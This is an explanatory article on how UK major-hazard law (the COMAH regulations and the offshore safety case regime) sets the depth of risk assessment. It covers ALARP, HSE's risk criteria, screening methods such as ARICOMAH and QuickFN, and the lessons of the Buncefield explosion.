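# Proportionate depth of risk assessment in COMAH and offshore safety cases

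## The UK major-hazard regimes and the three depths of risk assessment

In British major-hazard law, proportionate risk assessment means matching the depth of a safety assessment to the size of the danger. Companies that run large chemical sites or offshore oil and gas installations must assess the risk of major accidents and show a regulator that they control it. The law does not specify how much analysis this takes. The operator of a small fuel depot may only need to compare its tanks and valves with published standards. If a chlorine works is next to a housing estate, its operator may have to calculate how often a release would kill people living nearby. People who write rules for advanced AI systems face a similar choice about how much assessment to require for each system.

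A hazard is a property or situation that could do damage, such as a full tank of petrol. Risk is the likelihood of a specific effect within a given period, such as the chance that a fire at the tank kills someone this year. An operator can have a very large hazard and a small risk, and much of what follows is about whether hazard or risk should determine the depth of the assessment.

### Chemical sites under COMAH

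*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) govern major hazards onshore. They replaced the 1999 regulations on 1 June 2015. According to the COMAH web guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the regulations implement the European Union's Seveso III Directive, except for its rules on land-use planning.

Whether COMAH applies depends on what a site holds and how much of it. Schedule 1 of the regulations gives two threshold quantities for each dangerous substance or class of substances, the first for lower-tier sites and the second for upper-tier sites. The thresholds are 5 and 20 tonnes for the most acutely toxic class, and 50 and 200 tonnes for the next class down. Operators must also count substances that could foreseeably form during a loss of control, so a site can fall under COMAH because of what a fire or runaway reaction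 would produce. The regulations exclude military sites, radiation hazards, most transport of dangerous goods, and offshore oil and gas.

The main duty applies to both tiers. Regulation 5(1) requires every operator to "take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to limit their consequences" for people and the environment. Regulation 5(2) requires the operator to demonstrate to the competent authority that it has done so. The competent authority is HSE and the environmental regulator acting jointly, with the Office for Nuclear Regulation replacing HSE at nuclear sites. Every operator must also write a major accident prevention policy, which the regulations explicitly require to "be proportionate to the major accident hazards".

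Only upper-tier operators have to write a safety report. In it the operator must demonstrate that:

- its prevention policy and safety management system are in effect;
- it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them;
- it has built adequate safety and reliability into the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the plant;
- it has an internal emergency plan.

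The report must also give the authority enough information to decide what others may build nearby.

Schedule 3 lists the minimum contents, which include a description of the site and its surroundings, an inventory with maximum quantities, an account of the processes, a review of past accidents with the same substances, and a description of the equipment that would limit an accident's effects. The most important requirement for depth is that the operator describe accident scenarios in detail, together with "their probability or the conditions under which they might occur". The "or" means an operator can satisfy the schedule without calculating any frequencies. Welsh, an HSE specialist, described the approach to the 1999 regulations in *Assessment of the Predictive Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports* and likewise wrote that COMAH does not specifically require quantified risk assessment.

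Schedule 3 offers no such alternative on consequences. The operator must assess the extent and severity of the accidents it has identified, with maps or equivalent descriptions of the areas they would affect. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids, written for its own assessors under the 1999 regulations, interprets this as requiring operators to quantify the consequences of a representative set of accidents, including the deaths and serious injuries expected from the worst one. Even the simplest safety report therefore includes some calculation, and reports differ most in how far the operator goes in estimating likelihood.

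### Offshore installations and the safety case

The offshore regime grew out of the Piper Alpha accident of 6 July 1988, which destroyed a major oil production platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his report, published on 12 November 1990, made 106 recommendations. According to Barrell (1992), the government immediately accepted them all. One was that a single body, an offshore division of HSE, should regulate safety at sea. Others led to the safety case, in which the company responsible for an installation sets out its hazards and how it controls them. According to HSE's evaluation of the first safety case regulations, ministers made them in November 1992 and they took effect from 31 May 1993. Cullen's views on quantification also matter for the choice of depth offshore.

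Their present successor is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which covers the territorial sea and the British continental shelf. The 2005 regulations still apply to internal waters such as estuaries, as HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* notes. Under the 2015 regulations, the duty holder (the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile drilling rig) must demonstrate that its management system is adequate, that it has arrangements for auditing that system, and that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident. It must also show that it has evaluated all major accident risks, with "their likelihood and consequences assessed". This wording does not contain the "or" found in COMAH, so an offshore duty holder must address likelihood, although the regulation does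 not require a numerical estimate.

The two regimes differ most in what happens after the document is submitted. Offshore, an operator may not run a production installation until the competent authority (HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly) has accepted its safety case. The operator must submit it at least six months before operation begins. For a mobile rig, the owner must submit it at least three months before moving the rig into British waters to work.

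A COMAH safety report, unlike an offshore safety case, does not need to be accepted. The authority examines the report and sends the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time. It must prohibit operation if the operator's measures are "seriously deficient", but otherwise the plant can keep running. The regimes differ less for new sites, because the operator must have the authority's conclusions on the corresponding report before starting construction and again before starting operation. These conclusions are not a licence, however, and an existing site can keep operating while it waits for them.

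A thin assessment therefore has different consequences under the two regimes. An offshore duty holder who submits one may not be permitted to operate. A chemical operator can expect a demand for more analysis while production continues, unless the plant's safety measures are seriously deficient. The chemical operator must review even an adequate report at least every five years, after any major accident, when new knowledge justifies it, and before any modification with significant consequences for major accident hazards.

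### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE reads "all measures necessary" as a duty to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Taken literally, the phrase would set no limit, because an engineer can nearly always think of another safety measure. Risk is ALARP when any further measure would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth, so an operator must still install a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors that HSE has since withdrawn, adds that controls must at least match authoritative good practice, however low the site's estimated risk.

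ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. If every remedy were ruinously expensive, an operator could pass the test while people remained in serious danger. HSE addresses this weakness with its tolerability of risk framework, which it first set out for nuclear power stations and restated for all its work in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001.

The framework divides risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are at the top, and HSE would rule them out whatever the benefits of the activity, unless there were exceptional reasons. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom. They are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE would not usually ask for more unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. Tolerable risks are in between. People put up with them for the sake of jobs, fuel or cheaper goods, and expect someone to have assessed them properly, reduced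 them to ALARP and kept them under review.

HSE attaches numbers to the boundaries for risks of death. The first measure is individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies. The upper limit of tolerability is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 a year for workers. The lower boundary, below which risk is broadly acceptable, is 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE defends the lower figure by comparing it with the risk of dying from any cause, which it puts at about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. An added risk of 1 in a million increases that by one part in ten thousand.

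HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in mining and quarrying, a category that included offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564 a year, about a fifteenth of the limit for workers. An industry average can hide a small group at much higher risk, so some workers may not have been well inside the limit. Still, the figure suggests that most disputes between operators and inspectors will concern the tolerable region, where the question is whether the operator has done enough.

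### Accidents that kill many people

Individual risk does not show how many people a single accident could kill. A plant might expose each of ten thousand neighbours to a very small yearly risk and still be able to kill hundreds of them in one accident. Societal risk is meant to capture this by relating the frequency of accidents to the number of people they kill. HSE's criterion is that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years. The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity as a whole, such as everything one company makes and stores within one site boundary.

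This number came from a political judgement about the risks around Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE published studies of the area's refineries and chemical plants in 1978 and 1981. The first study found the risks unacceptable, and the companies agreed to make improvements. The second put the risks about twenty times lower, partly because the plants were safer but also because the assessment methods had improved. Parliament discussed the reports, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE later based its criterion on that judgement.

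The Canvey episode also shows how flexibly HSE has treated numerical risk criteria. The highest individual risk in the second study was about 3.5 in 100,000 a year, roughly a third of today's limit for the public, and HSE asked for no further reduction. Critics thought this too lenient. HSE replied, in a passage reproduced in its assessment guide, "We are not tied to a particular numerical level of acceptable risk", and warned against automatically applying the Canvey conclusions elsewhere. The guide is firmer about places like Canvey where several sites threaten the same person. Their combined risk must be ALARP and below 1 in 10,000 a year, because the limit applies to the person's total risk rather than to the risk from each site.

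The societal limit is even less binding. In its withdrawn circular, HSE calls the region above the limit "uncomfortably high" but says its policy at the time was not to enforce reductions where the only objection was societal risk. Operators were to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes all the limits as guidelines to be used with common sense. It adds that the societal criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

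In practice, industry gives the numbers more authority than those caveats imply. HSE describes the document on its website as an account of how inspectors evaluate risk, and says it would not expect the average duty holder to look at it. Yet Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, report that industry widely uses the document to set the boundaries between the three regions.

### The three depths

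An operator finds out which region its risks are in by assessing them. HSE's assessment guide distinguishes three kinds of risk assessment, which differ in depth.

In a **qualitative assessment**, the assessor comprehensively identifies and describes the hazards of an activity. The assessor compares representative examples with standards and relevant good practice, without calculating how often an accident will happen.

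**Semi-quantitative assessment** adds rough measures of frequency and consequence. The assessor may sort possible events into broad categories, such as "once in 100 to 1,000 years" and "one to ten deaths", to compare the events and set priorities.

**Quantified risk assessment** (QRA) expresses in numbers how often a specified level of harm will befall specified people, and how extensive it will be. HSE's definition also requires the assessor to compare the result with specified risk criteria.

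A hose that carries liquefied gas from a road tanker into a storage vessel illustrates the three depths. In a qualitative assessment, the operator would describe how the hose could fail and check the hose, its shut-off valves and the unloading procedure against the industry code. In a semi-quantitative assessment, the operator would also place the failure in a frequency band and a severity band. In a QRA, the operator would estimate how often such hoses fail and how likely the gas is to ignite, work out who would be within reach of the fire, and add the result to the yearly risk of death for a person living at the nearest house.

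A deeper assessment describes the identified hazards more precisely, but every depth requires a thorough search for them. Only the qualitative definition contains the word "comprehensive", and an assessment that misses a way for the vessel to burst is defective at any depth.

The three depths of risk assessment are best understood as points on a continuous scale. In HSE's circular, the appropriate assessment varies "gradually in depth and level of quantification" from one end to the other, with intermediate levels where they are useful. Operators have some choice even at the deepest level, because HSE reminds its assessors that QRA need not mean a full set of risk contours (lines on a map joining places of equal individual risk) and societal risk curves. One report can also mix depths. In a stepwise method the circular describes, an operator compares its broadly acceptable accidents with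 standards and keeps the detailed work for those in the tolerable region.

### What proportionality decides

Proportionality is the principle that effort should match the scale of the hazard and the level of risk. It governs how deep an assessment should be, as well as two further decisions. The three decisions are easy to confuse because they tend to vary together.

The closer a risk lies to the intolerable boundary, the more rigorous the assessment HSE expects, from qualitative analysis for low risks to quantitative risk assessment (QRA) for high ones.

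The required depth of the ALARP argument also depends on the level of risk. An operator whose risks are broadly acceptable may rely on codes and established good practice, provided they are up to date and relevant to the plant. An operator whose risks are in the tolerable region must make a case specific to its site, explaining what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done so. The higher the risk within that region, the harder the operator must look for further measures and the stronger its reasons for rejecting them must be. The depth of this argument is separate from the rigour of the risk assessment, because an operator could calculate its risks precisely without seriously looking for ways to lower them.

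The last decision is how large a disproportion between cost and benefit counts as gross. The circular is more tentative here, saying only that proportionality "may also be appropriate". The usual measure is the gross disproportion factor, the ratio of a measure's cost to its benefit above which the operator may refuse it. HSE assumes that the factor is at least 1 throughout the tolerable region, because anything lower would be biased against safety, and that it rises with risk. Suppose a measure costs £3 million and brings benefits worth £1 million. The operator may decline it if the limiting factor is 2, but must adopt it if the factor is 10. The circular mentions 10 as a suggested upper value, but says it is "still unclear" how the factor rises between the lower and upper ends.

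The right depth of assessment depends on the level of risk, which is what the assessment is supposed to determine. HSE avoided this circularity by starting with a rougher estimate of the worst accident the site could produce and how many people it might kill. An assessor can make this estimate before anyone has decided how much further analysis the site needs.

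## Sizing the worst accident before choosing a depth

The operator first works out how many people the site's worst accident could kill or injure. HSE's assessors do much the same when they receive a safety report. In its guide for highly flammable liquids, HSE tells them to skim the report for the site's activities, surroundings and maximum casualty potential, and to decide how much analysis the site needs before they test the operator's arguments in detail. Without this step, they could not tell whether a purely qualitative argument was enough.

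### What makes a hazard large

HSE's guide names five factors that determine how much analysis is proportionate:

- the scale and nature of the hazards, meaning how much the site holds, how big the vessels are, and how toxic or flammable the contents are;
- where the site lies in relation to people outside it;
- how densely those people live, and whether they are in homes, hospitals or schools;
- how many people work on the site;
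- how individual risk falls with distance from the plant, given the safety measures already in place.

An operator can get most of this from an inventory and a map, but the last factor also requires some idea of likelihood. HSE therefore sets the depth using both the worst possible consequences and the risk that remains with the existing safeguards working. Good safeguards can reduce the amount of analysis a site needs, but only up to a point, because they do not reduce the quantity of hazardous material the site holds. HSE's withdrawn ALARP circular bases the depth on the risk before the operator adds any further measures, so improvements the operator is only considering do not reduce the analysis required.

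The type of population matters because some people are easier to hurt and slower to escape. HSE's guide measures heat exposure in thermal dose units, which combine the intensity of the heat with the time a person spends in it. A dangerous dose is 1,000 units for an average member of the public and 500 for a vulnerable person. The guide assumes that an average person escapes from a long fire at 2.5 metres a second, and an old person or small child at about 1 metre a second. A fire might therefore kill people in a nursing home at a distance where office workers could escape.

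### Extent and severity

Operators were unsure what the required assessment of "extent and severity" meant, so HSE explained the phrase in *COMAH Safety Reports*, an instruction to its assessors. Extent is roughly the distance over which an accident is dangerous, and severity is the harm it does to the people within that distance. If one chlorine tank stands in open farmland and an identical one stands beside a housing estate, the same accident at each would have the same extent but very different severity.

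HSE gives two reasons for requiring this information even in the simplest report. First, the operator needs it to decide how deep the rest of the assessment should be. A company that wants to rely on published standards alone must show that its worst accident is small enough to justify this, which requires some estimate of casualties. Second, the local authority needs it to write an emergency plan for the area around the site. Planners have to know how far the danger reaches and how many people might need a hospital bed, however unlikely the accident is.

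Many operators resisted, because safety reports go on a public register and the figures would show how many of their neighbours an accident might kill. HSE asked its solicitors, who confirmed that it could legally enforce the requirement. It then offered operators three ways to present the information, each with a weakness:

- **A table of deaths and injuries** for each representative accident is the clearest, but the numbers look more exact than the models behind them.
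- **Bands of people at risk**, such as 20 to 100 or 100 to 500, avoid false precision. HSE warns that operators tend to choose the lower band, so that an estimate of 50 to 150 deaths becomes "20 to 100".
- **Hazard ranges drawn on a map** work for an accident that spreads equally in all directions, if the operator adds a commentary. They are not enough for a drifting gas cloud, because the number of casualties depends on the wind direction and the width of the cloud.

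HSE requires the operator to include severe but very unlikely accidents, whichever form it chooses. These accidents determine the depth of the assessment, and an operator might be tempted to leave them out.

### Constructing the worst case

HSE's guide for highly flammable liquids sets out deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The operator should assume that a storage tank is full and releases everything at once, however good its safeguards are, and that half the liquid surges over the bund, the wall built around a tank to catch spills. The operator should also assume that control and mitigation systems fail, and that the wind blows the flames towards people or vulnerable plant. For drifting vapour, the operator should model both an ordinary breezy day and a still night, when the air mixes less and the cloud usually travels furthest.

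The guide is less clear about how pessimistic the worst case should be. It lets operators neglect "incredible" accidents, such as meteor strikes or the simultaneous failure of several different safety systems. But it also tells them to calculate the consequences of the worst scenarios with no control or mitigation systems working. The most sensible reading is that an operator may not need to calculate the frequency of such an accident, but should still know how many people it would kill.

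A worst case can save a lot of work. If a fire fed by the whole contents of a tank could not kill anyone off site in any weather, HSE does not ask the operator to evaluate smaller pool fires. (A pool fire is one that burns above spilled liquid.)

The casualty estimate will still be rough. HSE generally expects the hazard range in a safety report to be within 50 per cent of the range its own models predict. If the true range is 200 metres, predictions of 100 and 300 metres would both be acceptable. The area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, so in an evenly populated district the 300 metre prediction would give nine times as many casualties as the 100 metre one. Assessors should therefore treat a figure of 60 deaths as meaning tens of deaths, rather than as evidence that the true number is below 100.

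Overly pessimistic predictions are also a problem when emergency services have to plan from them. HSE calls them "almost as bad" as grossly optimistic ones in that case, because the services might spread their crews over far too large an area. The operator may need a pessimistic assumption for screening and a more realistic one for the emergency plan.

### Estimating risk in order to decide how carefully to estimate it

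HSE's rule is circular because the depth of the assessment depends on a risk nobody has yet assessed. An operator can get around this by starting with a quick estimate that is likely to be too high. If the estimate is low, the true risk is probably lower still and the operator can stop. If it is high, the operator does not yet know whether the site is dangerous or the method was too pessimistic, so it replaces the crudest assumptions with better ones and tries again. At each stage it only has to decide whether more work could change the conclusion.

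The starting estimate needs little calculation. For explosives sites, HSE's *Risk analyses or 'predictive' aspects of comah safety reports* suggests that a small team with knowledge of the operations and materials and expertise in risk analysis should make an initial assessment. The team uses judgement to estimate the consequences and likelihood of each major accident scenario, usually giving approximate numbers of people harmed.

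HSE has sorted COMAH sites nationally in a similar way. Between 2001 and 2004, it used information from operators to make initial estimates of societal risk around every site. HSE's *Progress with societal risk around onshore, non-nuclear major hazards* (2009) reports that about 55 sites seemed likely to need new policies on nearby development and on safety measures at the plant. HSE could not have done a full quantified assessment of every site in that time, and it did not need one to see which sites deserved more attention.

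This approach depends on the starting estimate being pessimistic, because although an overestimate wastes some effort, an underestimate can end the process before anyone notices a serious danger.

### A screen that needs two numbers

HSE regards full QRA as the best available way to study societal risk, but acknowledges in the circular that it is slow and requires considerable technical skill, and that operators have been reluctant to pay for it. HSE therefore developed a quick screening method for its own assessors called ARICOMAH (the COMAH approximate risk integral). Hirst and Carter, two HSE specialists, published it in the *Journal of Hazardous Materials* in 2002.

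An assessor needs only two inputs for ARICOMAH: the largest number of people an accident could kill, written Nmax, and the yearly frequency f of an accident that kills that many. The site's FN curve plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. To estimate the frequencies of smaller accidents, the method assumes that this curve is a straight line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. Accidents that kill at least 10 people are then ten times as frequent as accidents that kill at least 100. HSE says that past accidents support this slope.

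The calculation follows from that assumption, although Hirst and Carter may have written it differently. The line must pass through the worst accident, so for every N up to Nmax:

F(N) = f × Nmax ÷ N

The potential loss of life (PLL), the average number of deaths expected per year, is then the sum of F(N) over every N from 1 to Nmax:

PLL = f × Nmax × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/Nmax)

Adding up the F values gives expected deaths because an accident that kills three people is counted three times, in F(1), F(2) and F(3).

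ARICOMAH originally produced a different measure, a risk integral that gives extra weight to large accidents. The usual method is to raise the number of deaths to a power greater than 1 before multiplying by frequency. With a power of 1.4, for example, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as about 630 single deaths. This reflects the view that society minds one large disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. HSE later decided that research had cast doubt on this explicit weighting. According to the circular, the tool calculates both measures, but assessors should use PLL to guide their decisions.

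### Where the boundaries come from

In the circular, HSE gives a PLL of 75,000 as the boundary between the tolerable region and the region it calls uncomfortably high, and 520 as the boundary below which societal risk is broadly acceptable. A PLL of 75,000 deaths a year would be absurd, so the figures must be in another unit. The derivation below is a reconstruction, but it fits HSE's numbers closely.

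HSE says it derived the upper boundary from its criterion that accidents killing 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. It drew a line with a slope of −1 through this point. Since 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01, the line is F(N) = 0.01/N a year, where F(N) is the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Adding up F(N) from 1 to 1,000 deaths gives a potential loss of life (PLL) of 0.0749 a year, or about 74,900 deaths per million years. This matches HSE's figure of 75,000 if its unit is deaths per million years and the largest accident on the line kills 1,000 people.

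HSE says the lower boundary is two orders of magnitude (100 times) below the upper one, but 75,000 is 144 times 520. The discrepancy disappears if the lower line stops at a smaller accident. A line 100 times lower, F(N) = 0.0001/N, gives 519 deaths per million years when the sum stops at 100 deaths, and about 750 when it stops at 1,000.

The older risk integral provides another check. The circular gives the integral's boundaries as about 500,000 and 2,000 but does not state the power used. Calculating the integral for the same two lines with a power of 1.4 gives values close to both boundaries.

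| Boundary | Assumed line | Largest accident | PLL: rebuilt | PLL: HSE | Risk integral: rebuilt | Risk integral: HSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortably high | 0.01/N | 1,000 deaths | 74,900 | 75,000 | 520,000 | 500,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | 0.0001/N | 100 deaths | 519 | 520 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Three round numbers (1,000, 100 and 1.4) and a choice of unit therefore reproduce all four of HSE's figures. The reconstruction is probably right, though the circular does not explain why the two lines stop at different places. A site with a PLL of 600 falls just above the lower boundary of the tolerable region, but it would have been broadly acceptable if HSE had continued both lines to 1,000 deaths.

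### Two invented sites

Suppose a small solvent warehouse stands next to a few workshops. Its worst accident would kill 40 people and has a frequency of 1 in a million per year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40 is about 4.28, so the PLL is 0.000001 × 40 × 4.28, or about 170 deaths per million years. This is about a third of the lower boundary, so the operator can use a qualitative assessment and compare its plant with good practice.

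HSE accepts good practice as enough only if the societal risk is broadly acceptable and no person or group faces a relatively high individual risk that is not ALARP. Someone who spends every shift at the warehouse's loading bay might be in danger from small fires that hardly affect anyone else. The operator has to check for such people separately, because the screen does not cover small accidents.

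The result also depends heavily on the frequency. HSE's guide gives 3 in a million a year as a typical frequency for the sudden catastrophic failure of a vessel. If a failure killed 40 people whichever way the wind blew, a warehouse with one such vessel would have a PLL of about 510, just under the boundary, and a warehouse with two would have a PLL of over 1,000. The operator could reduce the frequency for a single vessel to 1 in a million a year by arguing that the wind blows towards the workshops only a third of the time. HSE would accept that argument only if the accident did much less harm in other wind directions.

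A chlorine works upwind of a town might have a worst release that could kill 200 people, with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. The sum to 200 is about 5.88, which gives a PLL of about 11,800, roughly 23 times the lower boundary and a sixth of the upper one. The operator must make a case specific to its site, and comparing its valves with a published standard will not be enough.

The PLL doesn't determine exactly how much quantification the chlorine works needs, because HSE expects the depth to increase gradually as the risk approaches the upper boundary. A semi-quantitative assessment looks like the minimum. An assessor could reasonably expect QRA of at least the few large releases that contribute most to the risk, because an accident could kill 200 people and the result is well into the tolerable region.

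Both examples need a frequency, so the assessor still has to consider likelihood. The screen makes this task much smaller because the assessor can begin with a typical failure rate and one accident. HSE warns that these inputs may be very uncertain and that assessors should treat the result as an indication of the level of risk rather than an absolute value. If a result is close to a boundary, the operator would do better to refine the estimate than to argue about which side the site is on.

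### QuickFN

*QuickFN* (Fowler, Reston and colleagues, 2004) reports that ARICOMAH consistently overestimates the frequency of the worst accident when that accident could kill many people in one direction, as a wind-blown gas cloud can. The error grows with the number of deaths. It matters little when HSE is only ranking sites or deciding which need a closer look, but it matters more when an operator is deciding whether to buy a new safety system, because overestimating the risk makes the system's benefit look too large.

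HSE therefore commissioned the consultancy Environmental Resources Management to investigate a method between ARICOMAH and a full set of FN curves. According to HSE's *Development of an intermediate societal risk methodology*, the original work ran from May to October 2003. The resulting method, QuickFN, properly calculates the part of the FN curve that covers the deadliest accidents and extrapolates the rest.

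Fowler and colleagues tested the idea on two typical installations, one holding chlorine and the other hydrogen fluoride, both toxic gases when released. They started with a full model that included four types of weather, a detailed map of the surrounding population, and every significant leak from vessels, pipes and road tankers. They then removed accident scenarios and checked whether the curve changed for accidents with death tolls above a tenth of Nmax.

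For chlorine, five of the full model's 51 scenarios were enough: the sudden loss of a full vessel, the sudden loss of a half-full one, and leaks through holes of 50, 25 and 13 millimetres. All the tanker and pipework releases could be left out. For hydrogen fluoride, the number of scenarios fell from 69 to 12. A line with a slope of −1, drawn from the point at one tenth of Nmax down to the smallest accidents, completed each curve.

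The extrapolated lines were somewhat too low, so the method underestimated the frequency of accidents with few deaths, but Fowler and colleagues considered the approximation reasonable. Whether it is good enough depends on how an assessor uses it, because small accidents make up much of the PLL. On a line with a slope of −1, accidents that kill fewer than 20 people account for about 44 per cent of the PLL at the invented chlorine works, even though its worst accident kills 200.

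The shortcut also works much less well for flammable substances. Fires and explosions usually harm people over a smaller area than a toxic cloud does, so the worst accident kills fewer people and many ordinary accidents kill at least a tenth as many. When the researchers tried QuickFN on flammables, they could not leave out many scenarios without distorting the curve. The operator of a fuel depot may therefore have to do most of the work of a full calculation to get a reliable answer.

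HSE has since withdrawn the circular that contained the boundaries, and operators have found HSE's expectations hard to piece together. Neilson and Nicholls, in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, recount that trade associations asked HSE in 2020 to clarify them. The existing advice was spread across textbooks, websites and journal papers, and HSE and industry set out to collect it in a single guideline. The figures of 520 and 75,000 are best treated as an example of how a regulator can build a screen rather than as current limits.

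### Buncefield

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. The systems that should have stopped the tank overfilling failed, and petrol poured from vents in its roof. The petrol formed a dense, low-lying vapour cloud that spread about 250 metres in every direction, across the depot and into neighbouring areas, before it ignited.

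The Buncefield explosion caused widespread damage to homes and businesses and started fires that involved 23 large fuel tanks. *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*, a summary by the law firm CMS, records that 43 people were hurt, the fire burned for several days, and a large area had to be evacuated.

The usual worst case for this kind of site was much milder. HSE's guide for highly flammable liquids says that the event with the greatest hazard range at a storage tank is usually an uncontained pool fire, in which burning liquid spreads beyond the bund. A pool fire can kill people close to it, but it does not flatten buildings farther away. HSE added a note about Buncefield to the guide and told assessors to consult specialists about petrol, so the rest of the text probably reflects what people believed before the accident.

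The guide told operators not to dismiss vapour cloud explosions for the more volatile liquids, particularly if the liquid was warm or nearby structures could confine the vapour, and it listed an explosion among the possible results of overfilling. The mistake was about how large an explosion could be. According to HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)*, the severity of the explosion "would not have been anticipated in any major hazard assessment" of the depot before the accident.

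An error of this kind can change the depth of the whole assessment. In an invented example, whose figures are not estimates for Buncefield, a depot's operator believes that its worst accident is a pool fire that kills two people, with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. The PLL is 30 deaths per million years, far inside the broadly acceptable region, so the operator only has to follow good practice. If the real worst case is an explosion that kills 100 people with the same frequency, the PLL is about 5,200 and the operator needs a much deeper assessment. A cautious frequency estimate would not have corrected the error, because the operator would have had to overestimate the frequency of the pool fire more than 17 times before the screen showed that good practice alone was not enough.

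It is harder to say whether anyone should have foreseen the explosion. Lord Newton, the independent chair of the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, writes in a note to its *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* that the board at first accepted the common view among industry and British experts that the event was unprecedented. The board soon learned of incidents elsewhere involving large clouds of petrol vapour. HSE's guide lists studies of past major accidents as one way an operator might identify hazards, so a wider search might have raised the question earlier. Newton also writes that the violence of the explosion was still largely unexplained, so an operator who knew about the other incidents could not necessarily have calculated the damage.

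The casualty figures from Buncefield are a poor guide to how bad such an accident could be, because the explosion happened early on a Sunday. It did particular damage to industrial premises close to the depot, which would probably have had many more people inside on a working day. HSE's guide tells operators to take account of the time of day and day of the week when these make a significant difference off site, and an operator using Buncefield as its worst case should do so.

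HSE responded by treating petrol as a special case while it prepared separate advice for assessors. HSE's *Response to the Buncefield incident* lists later work on revised planning arrangements around large petrol depots, including a review of how much weight societal risk should have in those arrangements. It also lists new safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) concentrate on preventing petrol from escaping. They begin with a systematic assessment of how reliable each site's protective systems need to be, and nine of the recommendations that follow concern high-integrity systems for keeping fuel in the tank. Operators commonly use layers of protection analysis to make this assessment for overfilling.

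Better overfill protection makes an explosion less likely, but an operator still has to know how large one could be. HSE therefore sponsored a large programme of experiments and modelling. HSE's *Buncefield investigation* describes the programme as covering the flow of the escaping liquid, the formation and spread of the vapour cloud, and the explosion. The work was partly intended to develop methods that operators and assessors could use to work out what could happen if a petrol tank overfilled, before deciding how deeply to assess the risk.

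## Qualitative assessment against good practice

If a site's worst accident would kill few people and is very unlikely, the operator can usually argue that the plant is safe because it follows the relevant standards. In this qualitative assessment, the operator still calculates how far an accident would reach and how many people it would harm, but does not have to calculate how often accidents will happen.

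### From hazards to standards

The operator first looks for every way the site could have a major accident. HSE's guide for chemical warehouses lists suitable methods in order of depth, starting with checklists and reviews of past accidents. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a deeper method, in which a team works through the plant and asks how each part could depart from what its designers intended. Checklists are based on past accidents, so they suit familiar kinds of plant but can miss new dangers in unfamiliar ones.

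The operator then picks representative accidents to describe in detail. In its guide for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), HSE gives the example of six accidents that would all release gas at a similar rate. The operator needs to describe the consequences of only one of them, but still has to consider how likely the other five are.

For each representative accident, the operator names the standards for controlling the hazard, which may be HSE guidance, British or international standards, or trade association codes. HSE's Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. If a company on trial for a safety offence has not followed the relevant part of a code, the court will find it at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. An operator can also use its own standards, but must show with a risk assessment that they are fit for purpose.

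Citing a standard proves little unless the operator also shows that it is current, relevant and met. Standards bodies revise their documents regularly, and a major accident anywhere can change what engineers believe about how often a component fails. HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* (2025) covers so many changing documents that HSE tells assessors to use it only as an aide-mémoire. A relevant standard must cover the plant being assessed, so a code for drums of solvent would not be enough to justify the design of a bulk tank. The operator can show that it meets a standard for electrical and control equipment by giving HSE samples of its design, inspection and maintenance records.

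The operator must also explain any gap between the plant and the standard. A new plant should meet current good practice from the start. An older plant has to meet it as far as is reasonably practicable, and HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) accepts that this may not include everything expected of a new one. In that case, the operator should look for partial solutions or alternative measures. HSE considers hardware changes to LPG vessels on old sites likely to be impractical, and tells assessors not to worry if a safety report has little about such changes.

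### Why compliance can be enough

The argument depends on how a standard comes to count as good practice. Before HSE recognises a standard, it considers the risks to individuals and society, and the costs, benefits and technical feasibility of the controls. It favours standards that remove a hazard or control it through engineering over those that rely on procedures and protective clothing. The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016) quotes HSE's general guide to the regulations, which describes good practice as a consensus between regulators, technical experts, companies and others on what action is proportionate.

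The people who wrote and recognised the standard have therefore already weighed cost against risk for that kind of plant. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE circular for its hazardous installations inspectors, says that an operator whose good practice fully meets the ALARP requirement does not need to take explicit account of costs and individual risk again, although its legal duty remains. HSE's LPG guide says that risks at a site that follows good practice should "almost by definition" be ALARP or close to it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, says that inspectors can decide the great majority of cases by referring to good practice.

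The weakness of this argument is that a committee writing a standard has to think about a typical site. It might leave out an expensive fire wall because the wall would usually protect only two people. At a site where the wall would protect 200 people, the same money could buy a hundred times the benefit, and the committee's reason for leaving it out might no longer hold.

### The conditions HSE attached

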